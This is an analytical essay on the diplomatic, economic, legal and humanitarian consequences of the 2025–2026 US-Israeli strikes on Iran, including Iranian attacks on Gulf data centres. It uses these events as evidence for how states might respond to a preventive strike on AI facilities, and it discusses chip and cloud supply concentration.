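The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Both times they gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason and said they had to act before it was too late, which makes these attacks the closest recent parallel to a preventive strike on AI facilities. Iran responded to the second attack by firing on its Arab neighbours as well as Israel. Other governments therefore had to respond to attacks by both sides within a fortnight, and they condemned Iran far more readily than the United States, partly because of what Iran hit and partly because of who the attackers were.

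### What protects an attacker

Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto such an order. Iraq had no veto when it invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and no permanent member took its side. Four days later the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. Russia could veto any such order after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so each country decided for itself whether to impose sanctions, and China and India kept buying Russian oil.

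The size of the attacker's economy affects whether other countries choose to cut off trade with it. A country that stopped selling to the United States would lose a buyer of about 13% of the world's imports, whereas most countries could stop trading with Iran with little effect on their own economies.

| | United States | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto in the Security Council | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
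| Share of world GDP | About 26% | About 17% | About 2% | Under 0.5% |
| Share of world currency reserves held in its currency | About 57% | About 2% | Almost none | None |
| Formal military allies | 31 in NATO, plus Japan, South Korea and others | North Korea | Belarus, North Korea and a few others | None |

The dollar protects the United States from a reserve freeze like the one that surprised Russia in 2022. Western governments could freeze Russia's reserves because Russia held them in Western currencies. The United States needs few foreign reserves because it can pay in dollars, and other central banks hold dollars themselves. If one of them sold dollars in protest, it would lower the value of any it kept. China has much less protection because its central bank holds more than $3 trillion in foreign currency, about five times what Russia had before the invasion of Ukraine.

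Allies also hesitate to criticise the country that defends them. On 28 February 2026, hours after the bombing began, none of the five European members of the Security Council condemned the United States or Israel outright. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) quoted Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, who thought Europeans now saw every crisis in terms of keeping Washington engaged against Russia. He said this "vastly reduces their leeway to criticize U.S. actions in other arenas". He added that Britain and France had little sympathy for the Iranian government anyway.

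### What protects a target

Ukraine in 2022 had friendly neighbours who feared that Russia would attack them next, but Iran had no such friends. Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025 but did not promise to defend it. China buys most of Iran's oil, but after years of sanctions few other countries had much trade with Iran to lose.

Iran's reputation was also poor among the governments that might have restrained Washington. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. European governments resented Iran for supplying drones to Russia. A year later, Latvia's representative was still raising the drones in the Security Council and said Iran was now using them against its Gulf neighbours, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026).

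Iran's main protection was its ability to retaliate. Its missiles could reach American bases throughout the Gulf, and its coast lies along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed. Iran used little of this capacity in 2025 but most of it in 2026.

### The raid of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. The American bombers flew from Missouri and back, so they needed no foreign base. Iran's parliament backed closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the government left it open. Instead, after giving warning, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and killed nobody. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, had reached about $80 a barrel and was back below $70 that day.

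Most governments that commented either criticised Israel's strikes or called for calm. Russia, China and Pakistan drafted a Security Council resolution condemning the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, but the Council never adopted it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that the draft did not name the United States or Israel. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. NATO leaders met in The Hague that week and agreed to the large rise in defence spending that President Trump had demanded.

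In the months after the United States and Israel bombed Iran, other governments penalised Iran. France, Germany and Britain accused it of violating the 2015 nuclear deal and triggered the return of UN sanctions. In September the UN Security Council voted 9 to 4, with two abstentions, against a resolution that would have extended Iran's sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The three governments had their own long dispute with Iran, so they were not rewarding the bombing, but it had not made them any less willing to punish Iran.

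The United States suffered few international consequences for its short attack on a few nuclear sites. The cases of Iraq, Crimea and Ukraine had suggested this would be the result if the attack ended there. Whether it did is debatable, because the same attackers struck again eight months later, in a war that the first raid had not prevented.

### The war of 2026 and Resolution 2817

The second attack was much larger. On its first day, bombs hit about 20 Iranian cities and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. American and Iranian negotiators had just finished a third round of indirect talks and had planned another meeting for the following week. Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at civilian sites in the Gulf states and Jordan, and began attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

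At the Security Council's emergency session that day, China called the attack on Iran "brazen", and Russia and Pakistan condemned it. Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli strikes and Iran's response, citing the UN Charter. France called the escalation dangerous but sharply criticised Iran for obstructing nuclear inspectors. Britain condemned only Iran's retaliation.

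On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain had proposed it on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. The Council condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on seven Arab countries, called them a breach of international law, and demanded that Iran stop them and stop interfering with shipping. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had begun the war. It had 135 co-sponsors, the most for any Security Council resolution and nearly as many as the number of countries that voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

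China's ambassador said he had abstained because the text did not fairly reflect the conflict's "root cause" (Mishra 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, UN News). Russia then proposed its own text, which called on all parties to stop fighting but named none of them. Four members voted for it, two against, and nine abstained. Latvia's ambassador agreed with its principles but voted no because Russia was violating them every day in Ukraine.

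The 135 co-sponsors of Resolution 2817 were not endorsing the American war. More governments criticised the first strikes than supported them, and a country could object to missiles landing on Kuwait without approving of the bombing of Tehran. Co-sponsors could also have their own interests at stake. India, which had abstained in votes on Ukraine, co-sponsored this resolution. About nine million Indians live in the Gulf states, and India buys much of its oil there. Iran's envoy complained of a double standard, and the veto did produce one, because no text condemning the United States could have passed. But Iran also made it easy for other governments to side against it by firing at countries that said they had no part in the war.

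The veto later helped Iran, whose supporters could not get the United States condemned but could deny it the Council's approval. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a resolution aimed at reopening the Strait of Hormuz, although its sponsors had repeatedly weakened it in the hope that the two would abstain (Lederer and Amiri 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*). China's ambassador told the General Assembly that the Council must not give "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorised military operations (United Nations, *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*).

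As with the strikes on Iran, the international backlash against an attack on AI facilities would depend partly on how the target retaliates. If the target hits only the attacker, other governments can stay focused on who started the fighting, but if it hits third countries, those countries will have their own grievance against the target.

### What allies refused

Spain refused to let American forces use the jointly run bases at Rota and Morón for operations against Iran, so the United States had to move its refuelling aircraft elsewhere. President Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain, but on 30 March Spain also closed its airspace to American aircraft taking part in the strikes. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez defended the refusal again at the UN in September. Britain at first withheld its bases and then allowed their use only for strikes it regarded as defensive. Italy refused to let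 some American aircraft land at the Sigonella base in Sicily.

These refusals made the campaign more awkward but did not stop it, because aircraft can use other bases or take a longer route. Spain also kept both bases open for other American operations. By contrast, Turkey's refusal in 2003 kept an American division out of the opening of the Iraq war, because an army needs a border to cross. No third country imposed economic sanctions on the United States, just as none did after the invasion of Iraq.

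The Gulf states may turn out to be the more serious loss. Bahrain, home to an American naval headquarters, counted 808 missile and drone attacks between 28 February and the end of June. Kuwait told the Security Council that Iran had fired more than 1,700 missiles and drones at it, even though it had not let anyone launch attacks from its territory. Iran's envoy said that American bases make their hosts vulnerable. By late June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). They have not closed the American bases, and they would struggle to find another protector while Iran is still firing. But governments asked to host American forces for a strike on another country now know that they could be attacked for it.

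### What foreign publics thought

Opinion of the United States moved differently after the two attacks. The polling company Ipsos regularly asks people whether various countries will have a positive influence on world affairs over the next decade, and its *Attitudes to the Iran Conflict* (2026) gives results from before and after both attacks. The table shows the share who expected a positive influence from the United States.

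| Country | April 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 39% | 50% | 31% |
| Poland | 52% | 63% | 37% |
| Japan | 45% | 49% | 42% |
| Germany | 30% | 28% | 19% |
| Canada | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Indonesia | 56% | 40% | 27% |

The share rose in 18 of 28 foreign countries and fell in seven between April and October 2025, a period that included the June raid. The raid probably did not cause the rise, because Trump's tariff announcements had depressed the April figures. Still, any damage from the raid was too small to show in most countries, with Indonesia the clearest possible exception. The share fell in 27 of 29 countries between October 2025 and the survey of late March and early April 2026.

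The war did not cause all of the second fall either. In January American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Trump had been pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. Ipsos's 20-country average had also dropped 13 points in the year to October 2025, before falling another 8 points to 38%. The Pew Research Center was interviewing in 36 countries when the war began, and tried to separate the war's effect by comparing early and late interviews in each country, adjusting for differences in who answered. Pew's *What happens when war breaks out in the middle of a survey* (2026) reports that views of the United States worsened during the fieldwork in countries including Greece, India, Italy and Kenya, but did not change significantly in Spain or Germany, where they were already very negative.

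The main survey report, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026), found that a median of 74% disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran and 20% approved. Israel was the only country where a clear majority approved. But disapproval of his tariffs was slightly higher, at 77%. The share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35%. In Germany, 23% thought Washington considered the interests of countries like theirs, a lower share than in any of Pew's surveys from 2002 to 2007, the years around the invasion of Iraq.

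In an Ipsos poll, an average of 81% of people across 31 countries agreed that their own country should avoid getting involved militarily. In the United States, which had started the war, 71% agreed. People can agree with this and still approve of the bombing if another country does it, so these figures don't measure opposition to the war.

China gained from the comparison with the United States. People viewed China more favourably in 25 of the 36 places Pew surveyed and less favourably in six, according to an Associated Press report carried by WRVO (2026). Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) also found more confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump. These attitudes have not yet led any government to penalise the United States, but they would matter in a strike on China.

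### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the attack, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump that Iran might close the strait. He replied that Iran would probably give in first and that the US military could reopen the strait if necessary. Iran had left it open after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, which may have encouraged him. But the 2026 attack, in which the United States and Israel killed Iran's leader, threatened the government's survival, so Iran's restraint in 2025 was poor evidence of how it would respond.

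Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell close to zero within days. Brent crude passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126. The International Energy Agency, which coordinates the emergency oil stocks of rich countries, called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Its members agreed to release 400 million barrels, equal to about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and up to 30% of its traded fertiliser also normally pass through the strait, so farms and power stations faced shortages too.

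In April the IMF cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.3% to 3.1%, a loss of roughly $250 billion in output. This early forecast assumed a fairly short war, so the true loss is probably larger.

Most of the economic harm from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz fell on countries that had nothing to do with the attack. In 2024, about 84% of the crude oil that passed through the strait went to Asia. The United States produces more oil than it uses, so American drivers paid more for fuel but American oil companies earned more. A UN study found that the closure would have lasting effects on 61 developing economies, and the American ambassador cited the study to the Security Council as evidence against Iran.

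No third country has penalised the United States for the closure, so it has harmed the attacker much less than the rest of the world. The American attack set off the closure, but governments blamed Tehran for it in Resolution 2817. The United States still had to bear a longer war, with a naval blockade, ships to escort and mines to clear.

### The war in December 2026

A truce in April and a signed memorandum in June failed to end the fighting. The two sides exchanged strikes in late June, and the truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran hit several merchant ships. Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). By mid-October, oil flows through the strait had recovered to about 82% of their pre-war level, and exports from the Middle East as a whole were slightly above theirs because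 producers had found other routes.

In early December the talks were stalled. The United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Between 4 and 6 December, British maritime authorities logged six incidents involving tankers, five of which they classed as attacks. An American F-16 went down over the strait on 4 December, apparently after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. The initial attack was meant to force a quick surrender, but the war has lasted more than nine months, even though Iran has less than 0.5% of the world's GDP.

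### Four pairs of attacker and target

**The United States against China.** The United States would still have its veto and the dollar, and European governments would still want its help against Russia. But China is a very different target from Iran. In 2024 the United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China and only a few million dollars' worth from Iran. More than 100 countries trade more with China than with the United States. Their governments could condemn Iran in March 2026 and lose almost nothing, but in a conflict between Washington and Beijing they would lose money whichever side they chose, and many would probably choose neither. Public sympathy would also differ. In the Ipsos survey, an average of 43% expected China to have a positive influence on the world, compared with 38% for the United States and 22% for Iran.

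The larger difference between Iran and China is nuclear weapons. Iran had none, so the United States and Israel could kill its leader on the first day without risking the destruction of one of their own cities. An American president could not carry on such a campaign against China for nine months, hoping it would give in. Iran answered the June 2025 strikes with only a token salvo because it was weak and feared a bigger war with a much stronger enemy. China would have less reason to hold back, so June 2025 is weak evidence that it would respond to a limited strike in the same way. Japan and South Korea, which host most of the American forces nearby, would also remember what happened to Bahrain and Kuwait, and might refuse to let strikes start from their soil.

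**China against American capacity abroad.** China might prefer to attack American computing power in a third country, to avoid hitting American soil. It could veto any UN Security Council resolution against it, but attacking third countries is what did Iran the most diplomatic damage. The host country could claim self-defence and turn to its own friends, and in many cases it would have a defence treaty with the United States. China has only one formal ally, and Western governments could freeze its large foreign reserves. Its main protection is trade, since the EU buys more than €500 billion of Chinese goods a year. EU sanctions would probably start with goods that Europeans can do without, just as the EU left pipeline gas out of its sanctions on Russia. China would probably face heavier penalties than the United States did over Iran, but lighter ones than a country of Russia's size would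 face for the same attack.

**A great power against a small state.** The Iranian evidence fits this case best. If the small state has no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, the attacker's penalties may be as light as those for the raid of June 2025 or the seizure of Maduro, which many European members of the Security Council criticised softly or not at all. Much depends on whether the small state can hurt third countries. Iran could, because it lies beside a strait that the world's oil trade depends on, which made the second attack far more expensive than the first. A small state that hosted a large share of the world's data centres might have similar leverage, although it could not switch them off without hurting itself.

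**A small state against a great power.** A small state that openly bombed a great power's data centres would have no Security Council veto, and other countries could cut it off at little loss to themselves, as they did with Iraq in 1990. Retaliation would be a bigger worry than sanctions, since the great power could invade or bomb it. It would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the data centres covertly or leave the matter to a larger ally. Israel shows how much a patron can change this. It has about ten million people, and in 1981 even the United States voted to condemn its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2025 and 2026 the United States bombed Iran alongside Israel, and the Security Council condemned neither country.

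## Deaths and civilian dependence: the attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran's 2026 attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf provide the first evidence of how governments respond when bombing cuts off online services that their own people and companies use.

### The attacks from March to July 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Fires broke out, and the water crews used to put them out caused further damage. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed this to a nearby strike. But Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain site a deliberate target, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

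People across the region lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and online platform went down. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so from backups or copies they could still reach. According to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, AWS announced in September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres), and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

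On 11 March a missile destroyed a building in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre, and Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) called it a "digital security center". But Reuters, in ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), called it an administrative building. Iran's foreign minister said it was full of employees, and Iranian media reported an unspecified number of deaths, according to RTHK (2026). The strike disrupted soldiers' pay. Online banking also failed, but an apparent cyberattack had hit the bank the day before.

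Iran's military responded by threatening American and Israeli banks and telling people across the region to stay at least a kilometre away from them. A news outlet linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) listed as targets 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google, Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Iran later named 18 companies as legitimate targets.

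On 1 April a company site in Bahrain caught fire after an Iranian attack. The interior ministry did not name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon (Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The next day the IRGC claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai called the Oracle claim false, and on 4 April reported that debris from an intercepted projectile had hit the front of Oracle's building and hurt nobody (Lokmat Times, *Oracle Building in Dubai Internet City Sustains Damage From Falling Projectile Debris*, 2026). Some later accounts, including one from the Modern War Institute at West Point, still list an Oracle data centre among the damaged sites.

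After the truce collapsed in July, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time, but satellite images showed extensive damage, according to Goldman's CNN report, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran gave two reasons for the attack. The IRGC said it was retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear construction site, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Goldman cited a Telegram post that accused Amazon of serving US military intelligence, which is the only one of the two reasons that could make the building a lawful target.

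The attack most like a strike on an AI project happened in Iran. On 6 April an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, where staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, found no reports of casualties. The students had already left because of the war. A student who worked at the centre said it had no military connection, but several countries had sanctioned the university over alleged missile research. AI was probably not the main reason for the strike, since at least 30 universities had come under fire, according to Iran's science ministry.

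### Did the attacks draw a penalty of their own?

Resolution 2817 condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours as a whole, and no government appears to have added sanctions specifically for the attacks on data centres. Goldman writes that the United States "responded" by attacking an Iranian data centre, which would make that attack a penalty in kind. But Bank Sepah's role in paying soldiers was sufficient reason to attack its data centre, and Iran's military presented its own threats as the retaliation.

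In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies urged Washington to announce that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. This would have been a new policy, so an attacker in March had no clear warning of such a response.

These attacks do not show that striking data centres brings little international penalty. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and daily bombardment, and other governments had little left to take from it. It also hit only a handful of data centres amid many hundreds of missile and drone attacks. If a country with normal trade bombed an AWS site in peacetime, international attention would centre on that attack.

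The strike on Sharif University did not lead to government penalties either. TRT World's *Outrage grows after strike targets Iran's Sharif University* (2026) described growing international condemnation, but the first critic it quoted was an American congresswoman. The university's president wrote to universities abroad asking them to condemn the attack.

The attacks did more lasting damage to the Gulf states that hosted the data centres than to Iran. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests this was one of Iran's aims, since the Gulf had promoted itself to technology companies as a safe place to build. In September the UAE was considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a giant Emirati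 site more than a year after the announcement, although the war may not be the only reason.

### When a shared data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a state at war may attack military objectives but not civilian objects, which are everything else. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's lawyers describe the definition as universally accepted.

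A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI passes both tests. The particular building has to serve the military, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but the United States generally keeps its military data at home or on its own bases, and nobody has shown that American forces used the Gulf sites. An attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian and may not attack it to find out. Iranian state television seemed to describe such an attack when it said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy.

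Goldman is more permissive, writing that Iran "can legitimately claim data centers are military targets". He quotes Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, who pointed out that nothing on a data centre marks which data is military, and that to Iran, Amazon might as well have an American flag painted on it. RUSI agrees that an outside military cannot reliably tell who is using a big cloud site, since providers do not publish their clients and work can move between buildings. Just Security's lawyers argue that this uncertainty protects the building, whereas Iran treated it as grounds for targeting any site of a Pentagon contractor. Just Security has the better legal argument, because the presumption of civilian status exists for doubtful cases. But applied strictly, it would put most commercial data centres off limits, and few governments at war would accept that.

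Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Governments and lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to a building where military and civilian servers share racks. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective, so the loss of the civilian servers inside does not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does count, and that the attacker must try to spare those servers. On this view, an attacker that could cut off the military's access by hacking would have to do that instead of bombing.

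Both sides count deaths, injuries and physical damage outside the building, including indirect harm such as a patient dying because a hospital's systems fail. Neither side counts inconvenience. Just Security gives the example of a Dubai resident locked out of a bank account, which would count only if it led to something like severe hunger. The legal test therefore gives little or no weight to most of what Gulf residents lost in March, even though they noticed those losses most.

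A preventive strike on an AI project would have particular difficulty meeting the first test. A building's "purpose" can include its future use, but Just Security's lawyers require near certainty about that use and rule out attacks that offer only a potential advantage. Fear of a superintelligence that nobody has built would not meet that standard. Past training does not make a site a target either. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law scholar at Harvard, about an Amazon site in Indiana where Anthropic had trained Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used against Iran. He said the site could be a target if it was currently training the model for military operations.

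An attacker's best legal argument would be that the rival's army already uses the site, whatever the attacker's real motive. The owner can weaken that argument by keeping military work separate, which the law requires where feasible. South Korea built a dedicated military data centre, and when North Korea hacked it, civilian services were unaffected. Israel's military called an Iranian university linked to the IRGC "a civilian cover" for weapons development, according to Ramezani's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* (2026). A state that bombed a commercial AI site would probably describe it in similar terms.

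### Whether deaths raise the penalty

On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in September.

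No government seems to have penalised the United States specifically for the school strike in Minab. Opinion of the United States fell during the war, but the strike came on the first day, so surveys cannot separate its effect from that of the rest of the war.

In four experiments published in 2019, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies described Western military action to people in Britain and the United States and varied the number of civilian deaths. Support was lower whenever the toll was higher. The effect was moderate, and describing the victims in more human terms made little difference. But most respondents were judging action by their own country or a close ally, so the results are only indirect evidence about opinion in hostile or neutral countries.

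People closer to the fighting also care who caused the harm. Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed about 2,750 people in 204 Afghan villages in 2011. Harm caused by the NATO-led force reduced support for it and increased support for the Taliban, but harm caused by the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force. A foreign attacker may lose more support than a local one for the same number of deaths.

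Governments' reactions have followed the death toll much less closely than survey answers do.

| Event | Deaths | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | 11, including a French engineer | Security Council condemned it unanimously; the US briefly held back some fighter jets |
| US warship shoots down Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | Security Council expressed "deep distress" but condemned nobody |
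| US bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | China suspended military contacts and human rights talks |
| Missile from rebel-held Ukraine hits Malaysian airliner, 2014 | 298, of whom 196 were Dutch | EU adopted its first broad sanctions on Russia within two weeks |
| US missiles hit the Minab school, 2026 | 150–175 | No separate penalty |

The closest comparison is the two airliners shot down in 1988 and 2014. Almost the same number of people died in each, and in neither case did the attackers apparently mean to hit a passenger plane. Most of the dead in 1988 were Iranians, and Iran had few allies. In 2014 most were citizens of an EU country whose government could press its partners for sanctions. The EU was already considering tougher measures over Ukraine, and the deaths settled a close decision. Deaths seem to bring penalties mainly when the victims' own government can impose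 them or has allies willing to.

The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and called it a mistake. Only three Chinese people died, yet crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing for days. Washington paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the families and the injured. The anger faded quickly, and by November the two countries had signed a trade deal. Relations would be much harder to repair after a deliberate attack on Chinese soil, even if it killed nobody.

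### Who would die in a strike on an AI site

A finished data centre usually employs between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and an attacker could choose an hour when few of them were there. A large site under construction can have thousands of workers, and a government trying to stop a rival early might well attack at that stage. In the Gulf, many of those workers would come from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, whose governments would then have to respond to the deaths of their own citizens.

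Strikes on power plants could harm far more people than strikes on the data centres themselves. In 1991 the bombing of Iraq's power stations shut down water pumps and sewage treatment, and disease spread. Killing a rival's researchers could mean killing their families too, and an attacker could not describe that as a strike on equipment, as it might with an empty server hall. Iran's state news agency reported that an airstrike on 22 March killed an electrical engineering professor and his family, according to Hearst.

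### Building AI sites far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres far from cities so that sabotage would endanger fewer people. The Intercept compares the spread of American data centres to the Cold War "nuclear sponge", the missile silos that the United States put in the thinly populated Upper Midwest to draw Soviet warheads away from cities.

Companies are already moving in this direction to get cheap power. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new American data centres are planned for rural areas. A proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and power station, so damage there would be less likely to black out a town. Since 2022 the Chinese government has also steered data centres towards its western provinces.

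Striking remote sites would probably kill fewer people, but it would save the attacker less than one might expect. In the first section's invented example, suppose that fewer deaths cut the chance of broad sanctions and lost bases from 25% to 15%, and that the other ten points go to the mildest outcome. The expected cost falls only from 13.2% of a year's national income to 12.3%. If fewer deaths also cut the chance that the target goes to war from 5% to 4%, the expected cost falls to about 10.3%. The saving therefore depends mainly on whether the target's leaders care more about the deaths or about losing the project. Leaders who believe that AI will decide which country dominates will probably care more about the project.

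Supporters of MAIM would welcome a strike with lighter international consequences, since it makes their threat more believable. The state that owns the data centre would lose a source of protection. It might prefer to build near a city so that the likely deaths deter its rivals, although the law of armed conflict requires it to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas where feasible.

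Putting a data centre in a remote place also does not protect its customers. In a strike, a bank that runs on a remote cloud site loses its service just as completely as one that runs on a site in Dubai. A strike on a centre used only for training would cut off few outside customers, but companies can use many of the same chips both to train models and to serve the public, and may switch between the two.

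The United States and China also keep many of their nuclear missiles in remote areas. Montana, where a company plans a 7.2-gigawatt campus, has about 150 missile silos. Gansu and Inner Mongolia, two of the regions to which China is steering data centres, also contain new silo fields. The data centres and silos may be hundreds of kilometres apart, but officials watching incoming bombers or missiles would have little time to work out which they were heading for. If that confusion raised the chance of war by one percentage point, it would add about 2 points to the expected cost, more than twice the 0.9 points saved on sanctions.

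## Disruption of chip supply and cloud services

Even if a strike on a remote data centre killed nobody, it could cost companies in dozens of countries money, because chipmaking and cloud computing depend on a few suppliers with customers worldwide. Those losses could turn third countries against the attacker, but many of these countries rely on a likely attacker for chips, cloud services or raw materials.

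### How few suppliers there are

Companies that design AI chips, such as Nvidia, mostly pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC earned a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, the source of those two figures, also reports that AI chip orders were keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full.

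Before a data centre can use an AI processor, a factory has to mount it beside stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia, largely in Taiwan. In 2025 it was still sending processors from its Arizona fab to Taiwan for packaging. The United States had less than 3% of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips of all kinds, according to *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the fast memory, and SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025.

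Cloud computing is less concentrated, but American companies dominate it. At the end of 2025, Amazon had a little under 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had about 4%. These companies group their data centres into regions, and thousands of customers share each region. A company in Leeds may depend on data centres in Virginia without knowing it, because its payroll software supplier rents cloud capacity there.

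### Estimates for a halt in Taiwanese chipmaking

Most published estimates assume that China blockades or invades Taiwan, and none models a strike on the fabs alone. The blockade estimates come closest because they isolate the loss of chips better than the invasion estimates do.

*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, considered a blockade that stopped all of Taiwan's trade, without sanctions or fighting between the United States and China. It put well over $2 trillion of yearly economic activity at risk. About $1.6 trillion of this was the revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips. This simply assumes that an industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that come from TSMC. Another $565 billion was Taiwan's other trade, and about $270 billion was China's trade with the rest of the world, which would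 shrink as banks stopped financing it. Rhodium called the total a minimum. It measures sales that might not happen, so it is not comparable with a fall in GDP.

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics updated its January 2024 estimates, cited earlier, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). The new estimates combine the effects of lost chips, lost trade and a financial market shock over an assumed one-year crisis. In the blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and production of cars and home appliances falls by 30%. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips and trade between the United States and China ends, so production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home appliances.

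| Fall in GDP in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

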